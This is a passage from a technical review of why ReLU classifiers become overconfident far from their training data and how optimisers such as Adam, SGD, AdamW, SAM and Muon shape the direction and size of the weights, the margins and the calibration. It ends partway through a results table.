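- The network uses ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope instead of zero when off. Its layers can be fully connected, convolutional or residual, with average or max pooling.
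- No region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network. It fails, for example, where the output is constant because every unit in a layer is off.
- Inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly. The proof does not depend on the training method, so it applies to networks trained with either SGD or Adam.

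A small network with one input and two classes, A and B, shows the effect. Class B's logit is always 0, and class A's is

$$z_A = 3\max(0,x) - 3.5\max(0,x-2) - \max(0,-x).$$

Suppose that the training data lie between −2 and 2, with A on the positive side and B on the negative. Scaling up the input $x = 1$ gives:

| Factor $\alpha$ | $z_A - z_B$ | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A | 0.953 |
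| 2 | 6 | A | 0.998 |
| 10 | 2 | A | 0.881 |
| 14 | 0 | tie | 0.500 |
| 20 | −3 | B | 0.953 |
| 40 | −13 | B | 0.999998 |

Beyond $x = 2$ the gap is $7 - 0.5x$. Confidence falls at first, and at $x = 14$ the network gives A and B equal probability, as it should. After that its confidence in B rises toward 1, although every training example with positive $x$ belonged to A. The theorem guarantees that confidence approaches 1 in the limit, but it doesn't specify how far from the data high confidence begins or guarantee that confidence rises steadily.

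Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, do not behave like this. Each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples the bumps fade to zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal. The ReLU result therefore comes from unlimited straight-line extrapolation, and the softmax alone would not produce it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of such results, which concern ReLU networks. Many transformers, for instance, rescale their activations to a standard size before the last layer, which bounds the logits however large the input is.

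### Photographs are not far away

Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1. An SVHN house number lies within the same bounds as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and scaling it up soon pushes its pixel values past the maximum, so the result is no longer an image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

They scaled up random noise images and looked for the smallest factor at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. Networks can therefore be highly confident on meaningless images even when the pixel values are valid. However, these images are unlike photographs, because scaling noise by 8 and clipping it sets about seven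 in eight pixel values to the maximum.

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on ordinary OOD images. All the networks had the same weight decay setting, 0.0005.

| Training set | Optimiser | Own test images | OOD images | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam | 0.991 | 0.821 (letters), 0.654 (clothing) | 0.463 |
| SVHN | SGD with momentum | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10), 0.722 (classrooms) | 0.720 |
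| CIFAR-10 | SGD with momentum | 0.949 | 0.800 (SVHN), 0.738 (classrooms) | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD with momentum | 0.751 | 0.570 (SVHN), 0.592 (classrooms) | 0.614 |

The CIFAR-10 network was trained using SGD with weight decay and still had an average confidence of 80% on house numbers, so this combination does not prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar images. The table doesn't show which optimiser leads to more overconfidence, because the only Adam-trained network had a different architecture and an easier task.

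To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training batches and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first alters each noise image within a small range to make the network as confident as possible, then trains on the result. For the CIFAR-10 network, ACET cut the average confidence on SVHN, whose images look very different from the training set, from 0.800 to 0.263 without increasing the test error. It did not help on images more similar to the training set. Average confidence went from 0.738 to 0.745 on classroom photographs and stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100.

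This experiment is also good evidence that the theorem does not explain confidence on SVHN. The network after ACET is still a ReLU network, so it still becomes certain in the limit. Hein and colleagues could still push its confidence to 99.9% by scaling noise, although the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Yet its confidence on SVHN fell to about a third of its previous level. The theorem applies to both networks, so the difference must come from what they learned about inputs within the range of valid images.

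*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* examines the final layer's inputs, called features, to explain confidence on unfamiliar images. A deep network learns to detect whatever distinguishes its training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains less of this, so its features tend to be smaller and to form unusual combinations. Smaller features reduce the gaps between logits and lower confidence, whereas scaling an input up without limit raises it. Confidence stays high when an unfamiliar image produces features like those of a training class. In the paper's diagnostic experiments, this overlap contributed more to failures than extrapolation did.

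Partial overlap becomes much more harmful as the logits grow. Suppose a ten-class network's nine losing logits are tied, and the gap between them and the winning logit is half as large on an OOD image as on a familiar one. If the familiar gap is 5, confidence is 94% on the familiar image and 58% on the OOD image. If training has widened the familiar gap to 15, the OOD gap is 7.5, and confidence on the OOD image is still 99.5%.

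### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can correct logits that are too large by dividing them all by one constant $T$. This lowers confidence when $T$ is above 1 and raises it when $T$ is below 1. Liang and colleagues used it to detect OOD images. Guo and colleagues use it for calibration, and choose the $T$ that minimises the NLL on validation images. In their tests it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10. It did better on images than methods with many more parameters, which suggests that much of the miscalibration on familiar images comes from the scale of the logits.

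Fitting the temperature can run into the same problem as training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a unique best temperature exists if the network misclassifies at least one of the images used for fitting. If it classifies them all correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, where every prediction would be certain. A network can get every image in a small validation set right by luck, and temperature scaling then makes its overconfidence worse. One safeguard they describe is to forbid temperatures below 1.

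Temperature scaling can't remove the limit that Hein and colleagues proved. Dividing the logits by $T$ makes the gap between them grow like $\alpha/T$ instead of $\alpha$, which is still unbounded. In the two-class example, the network reaches 99.9% confidence in B at a factor of about 28. A temperature of 10 raises that factor to about 152, and a temperature of 1,000 raises it to about 13,800. But at a temperature of 1,000, the confidence at $x = 1$, well within the training data, is only 50.1%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show the same failure on a two-class toy dataset, whereas averaging over a Gaussian distribution of weights keeps the confidence below a bound that is less than 1.

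For photographs, the more practical weakness is that the temperature is fitted only on familiar images. It corrects the average gap between confidence and accuracy on those images, but the same correction may not suit unfamiliar ones.

### Newer image networks

Neural classifiers are no longer always overconfident on familiar images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA with three older designs on ImageNet and found that the three newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

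Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on corrupted photographs and on two other collections of ImageNet classes. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy as the images became less familiar. The older networks became more overconfident, but the newer ones became better calibrated because they had started out underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a more recent set of test photographs, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. All these images belong to known classes, so the tests didn't measure how confident the newer networks would be on images with no correct class.

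Temperature scaling undid some of this advantage. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it corrects an underconfident network by raising its confidence, which is the wrong change under a severe shift. At the two strongest corruption levels, it increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models for satellite and other geographic data, temperature scaling improved some models' ECE under the strongest shift and worsened others'.

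## What Adam's update does to the direction and size of the weights

Cross-entropy makes the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit on separable data, whichever optimiser trains it, but the optimiser affects the direction and speed of this growth. The direction of the weights determines which unfamiliar inputs receive high confidence, and their size determines how high that confidence is. Theorists have worked out much of this for linear classifiers trained with gradient descent and Adam, but far less for deep networks.

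### Two kinds of largest margin

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, has a weight vector $w$ for which $w\cdot x$ is the gap between the two logits on input $x$. The training data are linearly separable if some $w$ gives every example a positive margin $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$. If one such vector exists, infinitely many do. An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach a particular one of them.

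Doubling $w$ doubles every margin without moving the boundary, so a fair comparison between directions divides the smallest margin by the size of $w$. There are several ways to measure that size, and two of them matter here:

$$\gamma_2 = \max_{w}\,\min_i \frac{y_i\, w\cdot x_i}{\lVert w\rVert_2}, \qquad \gamma_\infty = \max_{w}\,\min_i \frac{y_i\, w\cdot x_i}{\lVert w\rVert_\infty}$$

The Euclidean norm $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of the weight vector, and the max-norm $\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among its weights. Maximizing the margin under the Euclidean norm puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Under the max-norm, increasing the size of a small weight does not increase the norm until that weight exceeds the largest one, so the maximum-margin solution tends to have many weights at the maximum size.

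Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a fixed, sufficiently small learning rate converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin from any starting point. An example's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so in the long run only the examples with the smallest margins affect the weights' direction. The weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the Euclidean maximum-margin solution. Convergence is very slow, with the remaining distance in direction of order $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps.

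In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum or drawing random batches did not stop the weights from turning toward the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, but switching to Adam did. The experiments used a small two-dimensional dataset with one of the two inputs multiplied by 20. After two million epochs, Adam classified every point correctly, but its weights still did not point in that direction.

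Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, identified where Adam goes instead: the largest max-norm margin. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Adam computes every gradient on the full training set.
- The stability constant $\epsilon$ is zero.
- The memory of the squared gradients is at least as long as that of the gradients ($\beta_1 \le \beta_2$).
- The gradient of every weight is nonzero at the start.
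- The learning rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite.

Under these conditions, $\hat m_t$ is close to the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is close to its absolute value. Their ratio is then roughly the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by about the learning rate. Moving each weight that far against the sign of its gradient is the quickest way to lower the loss if no weight can move further in one step. Adam is therefore roughly steepest descent under the max-norm, just as gradient descent is steepest descent under the Euclidean norm.

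Zhang and colleagues checked the result on 50 random points in 50 dimensions. They chose this dataset from ten because its Euclidean and max-norm solutions differed most. After a million steps, gradient descent had approached the Euclidean solution, with or without momentum, and Adam had approached the max-norm solution, both with $\epsilon$ at zero and at its usual $10^{-8}$.

### A two-point illustration

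The following example uses made-up data. The training set contains the point $(3,1)$ with label $+1$ and the point $(-3,-1)$ with label $-1$. The classifier has no bias term, and both weights start at zero.

The gradient always points along $(3,1)$, so gradient descent moves the weights in that direction. Adam with $\epsilon = 0$ divides each component of the gradient by that component's typical size. This removes the factor of three, so Adam moves the weights along $(1,1)$. If training stops when both classifiers have a margin of 8 on the training points, the weights are $(2.4,\,0.8)$ for gradient descent and $(2,\,2)$ for Adam.

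| Input | Gap, gradient descent | Confidence | Gap, Adam | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,1)$, a training point | 8 | 0.9997 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| $(-1,3)$ | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.98 |
| $(-1,1)$ | −1.6 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.50 |

The input $(-1,3)$ is orthogonal to both training points, so the data contain no information about its class. The classifier trained with gradient descent gives both classes equal probability, whereas the one trained with Adam is 98% confident. Adam can therefore produce confident predictions in directions that the training data never covered. Neither optimiser produces higher confidence on every input, though, since on $(-1,1)$ the gradient descent classifier is 83% confident and the Adam classifier 50%.

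Gradient descent's low confidence on $(-1,3)$ depends partly on the starting point. Every gradient is a combination of training examples, so gradient descent cannot change the part of the weights orthogonal to all the examples. If the weights start at zero, that part stays zero, but a random initial value remains unless weight decay shrinks it.

Adam's classifier tends to be more confident than gradient descent's on inputs with no preferred direction, if both have the same training margin. If the components of an input are independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the logit gap has standard deviation $s\lVert w\rVert_2$. The Euclidean solution has, by definition, the smallest $\lVert w\rVert_2$ among classifiers with the same smallest training margin. In the example, $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is 2.53 for gradient descent and 2.83 for Adam, a small difference.

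The difference can be much larger with many weak inputs. Suppose each point has one input of size 3 and a hundred of size 0.1, instead of two inputs, again with opposite signs for the two classes. At a margin of 8, the weight vector has length 2.5 under gradient descent and 6.2 under Adam. For noise with $s=1$, a gap of one standard deviation gives a confidence of 93% under gradient descent and 99.8% under Adam. Photographs are not independent noise, and two optimisers seldom stop at the same margin, so this calculation describes a possible mechanism and doesn't predict how a real network behaves.

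### Weak and useless features

Adam's preference for equal-sized weights does not depend on cross-entropy. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, found it with squared loss, which has finite solutions. Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs and $y$ the vector of labels. If some number $c$ satisfies

$$X\,\mathrm{sign}(X^{\top}y) = c\,y,$$

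then Adam, starting from zero, converges to weights proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(X^{\top}y)$, which all have the same absolute value. The same holds for AdaGrad and RMSProp, two other adaptive optimisers. The two training points above satisfy the condition with $c=4$. With squared loss, gradient descent would stop at $(0.3,\,0.1)$ and Adam at $(0.25,\,0.25)$. Both fit the labels exactly.

Wilson and colleagues then built a dataset on which equal weights generalise poorly. The first feature of every example equals its label $y$, which is 1 or −1, so that feature alone would classify everything correctly. The next two features always equal 1. Each remaining feature appears in only one training example, and a positive example has one such feature while a negative example has five. An adaptive optimiser gives all the features weights of the same size, $\tau$, and fits the training set. A new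 example shares only the first three features with the training set, so its score is $\tau(y+2)$. This is $3\tau$ for a positive example and $\tau$ for a negative one, so the classifier labels every new example positive. If positives are only slightly more common than negatives, its error is close to 50%. Gradient descent makes no errors on new examples as long as the training set has more than a third as many positives as negatives.

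They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, character-level language modelling and two parsing tasks. With equal tuning, SGD and SGD with momentum did better on new data than the adaptive optimisers in every task, even where the adaptive optimisers reached the same or a lower training loss. These experiments predate AdamW, and they compared the networks' performance but not their confidence.

### Training on small batches

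Networks rarely train on full-batch gradients, and smaller batches can change the direction of the weights Adam learns. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam when it uses one training example per step and cycles through the examples in a fixed order.

The change happens because Adam squares each gradient before averaging. Suppose one example pushes weight A by 1 and weight B by 1, while another pushes A by 1 and B by −0.8. The average push is 1 on A and 0.1 on B. Full-batch Adam divides each of these averages by its own size, so both weights move equally far. With one example at a time, the root of the average squared push is 1 for A and about 0.91 for B, so B moves only about 11% as far as A. Adam has then lost most of its tendency to move the weights equally far, and its steps resemble those of gradient descent.

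Baek and colleagues proved that on some datasets this makes Adam converge to the Euclidean solution. In these datasets, all inputs of a given example have the same absolute value, as in $(3,3,-3,-3)$. The squared gradient is then the same for every weight, so dividing by its square root rescales the step without changing its direction. The proof assumes $\epsilon = 0$, $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, a training loss that goes to zero, and a learning rate that falls like $t^{-a}$ with $2/3 < a \le 1$.

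For other data, the direction that the weights converge to varies. Baek and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the algorithm for $\beta_2$ close to 1, assuming that the direction of its weights converges. This version maximises a margin under a norm that depends on the dataset, and the norm can be the Euclidean norm, the max-norm or a different norm. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with one example per step ended up closer to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution than full-batch Adam did.

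Batch size makes no difference in the two-point illustration, because both points push the weights along $(3,1)$. Neither theorem covers ordinary training, which uses batches of dozens to thousands of examples and so falls between the two extremes.

### A small positive epsilon

In practice $\epsilon$ is not zero, and even $10^{-8}$ matters over a long enough run because the gradients shrink towards zero on separable data. Once they are far below $\epsilon$, Adam's denominator is nearly constant and its steps become proportional to the gradient. Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that Adam with a positive $\epsilon$ therefore ends at the Euclidean solution, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' result.

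Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile the two by following a single training run with a small, fixed $\epsilon$. They analyse full-batch Adam with bias correction and a learning rate that falls like $t^{-a}$, where $1/3 < a \le 1$. Early on, the steps follow the sign of the gradient and the classifier approaches the max-norm solution. Once the gradients have fallen to roughly the size of $\epsilon$, the steps start to resemble those of gradient descent. By then the largest weight is about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\gamma_\infty$, and the classifier is still close to the max-norm solution.

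It takes far longer for the classifier itself to turn. The weights are already large, so changing their direction requires a movement of similar size, and gradient-like steps are tiny. For $a<1$, the steps change character after a number of iterations of order

$$\bigl(\ln(1/\epsilon)\bigr)^{1/(1-a)},$$

while getting within a fixed distance of the Euclidean margin takes a number that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$. With $a = 1/2$, lowering $\epsilon$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ roughly quadruples the time until the steps change. For $a=1$ the two times are a power of $1/\epsilon$ and an exponential of such a power.

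Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight artificial datasets. At the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, $10^{-11}$, 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained even after the steps had become almost proportional to the gradient. So for practical run lengths, the max-norm solution better describes full-batch Adam on linear problems, although Adam does not ultimately converge to it. The later move toward the Euclidean solution can improve or worsen accuracy on new data, depending on the dataset.

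### How fast the weights grow

Gradient descent slows down as the margin grows, because its steps shrink with the gradient. In the two-point illustration, with learning rate $\alpha$, it reaches margin $m$ after about $t$ steps, where

$$m + e^{m} - 1 \approx 10\,\alpha\, t .$$

Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so its steps need not shrink as the loss does. At full step size, each weight moves by $\alpha$ per step and the margin grows by $4\alpha$, however small the gradient has become. The following step counts for the illustration are approximate and use Adam's default $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\epsilon=0$.

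| Training margin | Steps, gradient descent ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Steps, Adam ($\alpha = 0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 26,000 |

Gradient descent reaches a margin of 8 sooner than Adam, but Adam reaches a margin of 16 more than 300 times faster. Which classifier has larger weights therefore depends on the learning rates and on when training stops. If training continues long after the classifier fits every example, Adam's weights can grow much larger than gradient descent's.

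**Memory of past gradients.** At full speed, Adam with $\alpha=0.001$ would reach a margin of 16 in 4,000 steps. It takes longer because $\hat v_t$, an average of squared gradients, still includes larger past gradients. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the root of that average can fall by at most about 0.05% per step. If the gradient falls faster than this, the ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ drops and the steps shrink until the average catches up. In the illustration, the margin's growth settles at about 0.0005 per step, an eighth of full speed. With $\beta_2=0.99$, which gives past gradients less weight, the margin can grow by about 0.0027 per step. This limit doesn't apply in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues because the learning rate goes to zero, which slows the gradient's fall enough for the average to keep up.

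**The learning-rate schedule.** Once the average has caught up, Adam's margin grows in proportion to the sum of all learning rates so far, while gradient descent's margin grows with the logarithm of this sum. Zhang and colleagues prove that no weight exceeds the sum by more than a constant from the early steps. If the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$, Adam's weights can grow like $\sqrt t$, and if it falls like $1/t$, they can grow only like $\ln t$. If the sum is finite, growth stops. For example, 10,000 steps at 0.001 followed by 10,000 at 0.0001 add up to 11, so no weight can move much further than 11 from where it started.

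Once the gradients fall below Adam's constant $\epsilon$, the margin grows only logarithmically, as it does under gradient descent. With the default $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, this happens in the illustration at a margin of about $\ln(10^8)\approx 18$, where the confidence on the training points is already within about $10^{-8}$ of 1. The default therefore does not prevent near-certainty. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 would slow the growth once the margin reached about 7.

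### Weight decay and the limit on each weight

Weight decay is the only one of these influences that can stop the growth while the learning rate stays constant. Its effect depends strongly on how the optimiser applies it. AdamW, as most analyses write it, multiplies the decay by the learning rate:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}} + \lambda\, w_{t-1}\right)$$

The ratio is at most about 1 in absolute value over a long run. A weight of size $1/\lambda$ then loses as much to decay in each step as Adam can add, so it can't grow further. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for minimising the training loss with no weight larger than $1/\lambda$. If the loss is convex, as it is for a linear classifier, that point minimises the loss under this limit.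 The theorem omits $\epsilon$, requires $\beta_1\le\beta_2$ and a non-increasing learning rate with an infinite sum, and doesn't guarantee that AdamW converges. Xie and Li also give a counterexample with $\beta_1>\beta_2$, in which AdamW converges to a point that doesn't satisfy the KKT conditions.

The limit is often too loose to matter. With $\lambda=0.01$, it allows every weight to reach 100. Weights that start above the limit approach it at a rate set by $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates. With the same $\lambda$ and $\eta=0.001$, reducing the excess by a factor of 2.7 takes 100,000 steps.

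L2 regularisation behaves differently because it changes the loss that the optimiser minimises. As Xie and Li note, if Adam with L2 regularisation converges, it should converge at least to a stationary point of the regularised loss. A linear classifier with L2 regularisation has only one stationary point, so Adam and gradient descent must then end at the same weights. Any difference in their implicit bias disappears. The two-point illustration shows how much the form of regularisation can matter at the same setting, $\lambda=0.01$:

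| Method | Final weights | Training margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with L2 or weight decay | (1.6, 0.5) | 5.2 |
| Adam with L2 | (1.6, 0.5) | 5.2 |
| AdamW, $\epsilon=0$ | (100, 100) | 400 |
| AdamW, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | (6.6, 2.3) | 22 |

These results are from the end of very long runs. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, AdamW's weights finish close to the direction of gradient descent's, because its steps have come to resemble gradient descent's by the time weight decay balances them. However, its margin is still four times as large. Using the same weight-decay setting for SGD and AdamW can therefore leave the AdamW classifier far more confident, simply because that setting regularises it less.

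### Nonlinear networks

The theorems about linear classifiers do not establish how deep networks behave. In a linear classifier, the direction of the weights determines the boundary between the classes, but a deep network also changes its features during training, and very different functions can have equally large margins relative to the size of their weights. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to deep ReLU networks only when a single layer trains and the ReLUs eventually stop switching on and off. Fan and Szepesvári leave neural networks, random batches and constant learning rates to future work.

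Some of the theory carries over to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine-learning research, recounts that Lyu and Li extended the margin result for gradient descent to these networks. Lyu and Li also saw margins grow relative to the weights in small image networks. In 2024, Tsilivis and colleagues obtained a comparable result for Adam-like optimisers, using the max-norm. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), that result does not establish which features the network learns or how complex its decision boundary is, and several solutions may satisfy its conditions.

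Vasudeva and colleagues studied these features in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, using artificial data with one cluster of points for the negative class and two for the positive class. The horizontal position separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and also uses the vertical position. They proved that gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. Adam without its moving averages, which follows the gradient's sign, keeps some units pointing diagonally upwards and others downwards. Its boundary is bent and, under some conditions on the clusters, makes fewer errors. The vertical part of the gradient is too weak to keep the units away from the horizontal axis under gradient descent, but the sign update makes it as strong as the horizontal part.

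The equalising effect improves Adam's accuracy here, but it severely reduced it in the construction by Wilson and colleagues. The effect helps when the weak features carry information about the class. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam-trained networks were more accurate than SGD-trained ones on six benchmarks where a simple feature, such as the background of a photograph, is misleading. They caution that a preference for simple solutions is not always harmful.

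Richer features could raise or lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A network that uses more features reacts to more of what an unfamiliar image contains, which may give it more evidence for a wrong class or more conflicting evidence. The proofs by Vasudeva and colleagues can't show which happens, because they replace cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with a linear loss whose slope stays the same however large the margin becomes. They also assume unlimited data and fixed output weights. The proofs therefore describe the direction of the hidden units' weights, but not how large the logits grow under cross-entropy.

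## Margins, curvature and calibration under different optimisers

The theory of linear classifiers leaves open how margins grow in deep networks and how this affects their probabilities. Morosini and colleagues trained small image networks with several optimisers and tracked margins, ECE and sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss around the current weights. If sharpness determined calibration, it could help predict which optimisers produce overconfident networks. ECE and sharpness rose and fell together on training images. On test images, they did so under SGD but not AdamW.

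### Five optimisers on a small network

Morosini and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and held out another 5,000. The network was small enough that they could estimate sharpness repeatedly during training. They used gradient descent, SGD, AdamW, SAM and Muon, each at four learning rates.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change for the worse. With $L$ for the loss on the current batch, each step has two parts:

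$$\tilde\theta_t = \theta_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta_t)$$

SAM moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ along the loss gradient, computes a second gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Each step therefore requires two gradient computations instead of one.

Muon treats a layer's weights and their gradient as matrices. The gradient matrix is a sum of independent directions of different strengths, and Muon makes these strengths roughly equal. If the gradient is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, SGD moves the layer 100 times as far in the first, while Muon moves it about equally far in both. Adam has a similar equalising effect, but on individual weights.

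Training ECE and sharpness both started low, rose together and fell again late in training. Sharpness rose until training reached what researchers call the edge of stability. For plain gradient descent, this is a curvature of about $2/\alpha$, above which each step overshoots by more than the last. The correlations between ECE and sharpness over the course of training were:

| Optimiser | Training images | Test images |
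|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The test correlations varied considerably with the learning rate for AdamW (standard deviation 0.15) and Muon (0.28), so neither shows a consistent relationship. These numbers also don't measure the size of the ECE. A network can have a correlation of 0.97 and be badly calibrated throughout, so AdamW's 0.15 is not evidence that it produces more overconfidence than SGD.

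Muon's training ECE fell to nearly zero while its test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues attribute this to very large training margins, which left the network overconfident on test images that it misclassified. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, its training ECE equals one minus its average confidence, so a value near zero only means that its average confidence on the training set is close to one. Adam's steps don't necessarily shrink with the gradient, so its margins may keep growing in a similar way.

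Morosini and colleagues also asked whether calibration improves because training ends in a flat region or because it avoids steep directions on the way. They compared SAM with Muon and with BulkSGD, which removes the part of each gradient that lies along the one, three or five most sharply curved directions. SAM kept sharpness below SGD's, but its training ECE peaked about as high. Training ECE peaked much lower with Muon and BulkSGD, even though BulkSGD's sharpness climbed into the thousands. They concluded that avoiding steep directions improves calibration more than ending in a flat region does, but this holds only on the training images.

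### A bound on ECE from the margins

Morosini and colleagues explain the link between ECE and sharpness through the margin. Their robust margin $m_\varepsilon(x,y)$ is the smallest margin that the network has on any input within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. They prove that, for $K$ classes,

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le (K-1)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m_\varepsilon(X,Y)}\bigr].$$

The proof first bounds ECE by the average gap between confidence and correctness (1 or 0) on individual inputs. This bound holds because over- and underconfident predictions within a bin partly cancel. If a prediction is right, the gap equals $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. If it is wrong, the gap is the probability of the predicted class, which is part of $1-p_y$. The gap is therefore at most $1-p_y$ in both cases. By the softmax formula, $1-p_y=S/(1+S)\le S$, where $S$ is the sum of $e^{-(z_y-z_j)}$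 over the $K-1$ other classes $j$. The margin $m$ is the smallest difference $z_y-z_j$, so each term of $S$ is at most $e^{-m}$ and $S$ is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$. This limit still holds with the robust margin in place of $m$, because the robust margin is never larger.

On test data the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose a ten-class network has a robust margin of −2 on a quarter of its test images. These images alone contribute $9 \times 0.25 \times e^{2} \approx 16.6$ to the bound, although ECE cannot exceed 1. The bound is loose because the last step of the proof replaces $1-p_y$, which is below 1, with $9e^{-m}$, which is about 66.5 at a margin of −2.

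Milder mistakes would not lower the bound much. Every misclassified image has a margin of zero or less, so for a ten-class network the bound is at least nine times the error rate and exceeds 1 when the error is above 11%. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can exceed 1 and don't claim that it is tight.

The bound is much more informative on a training set that the network classifies perfectly. The training ECE then lies between $Q/K$ and $(K-1)Q$, where $Q$ is the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training images. If every margin in a ten-class problem is at least 8, the training ECE is at most about 0.003.

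$Q$ also limits the sharpness. Morosini and colleagues measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the curvature of the loss:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{\top}\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^{\top}\bigr)J_i$$

Here $p_i$ contains the class probabilities for image $i$, and $J_i$ describes how its logits respond to small changes in the weights. The middle factor comes from the softmax and approaches zero as one class's probability approaches 1. With two classes it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the classes are tied, 0.018 at a logit gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8.

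Large training margins therefore produce a low training ECE and, as long as the $J_i$ stay bounded, a flat loss. Neither guarantees good calibration on new images. The loss can be flat because the network's confidence on its training images is close to 1, and its confidence may be just as high on test images that it misclassifies.

### Accuracy and ECE with four optimisers and four losses

Morosini and colleagues next trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They ran each combination of optimiser and loss for 10,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 for AdamW and 0.01 for SGD, Muon and SAM. Besides ordinary cross-entropy, they tested three losses meant to improve calibration.

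Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 100% and divides the rest among the other classes, so very wide logit gaps raise the loss. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of $1-p_y$, which gives little weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. CalMO (calibration with margin objective), which Morosini and colleagues designed on the basis of their theorem, adds two penalties to the cross-entropy:

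$$L = \ell_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_r\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\bigr) + \lambda_s\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The input $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the training image after small pixel changes chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. The first penalty grows with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much the predicted probability distributions for the original and altered images differ. The second penalises margins that change quickly when the image changes.

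Test accuracy and ECE were:

| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2%, 0.081 | 81.0%, 0.082 | 78.0%, 0.029 | 80.1%, 0.056 |
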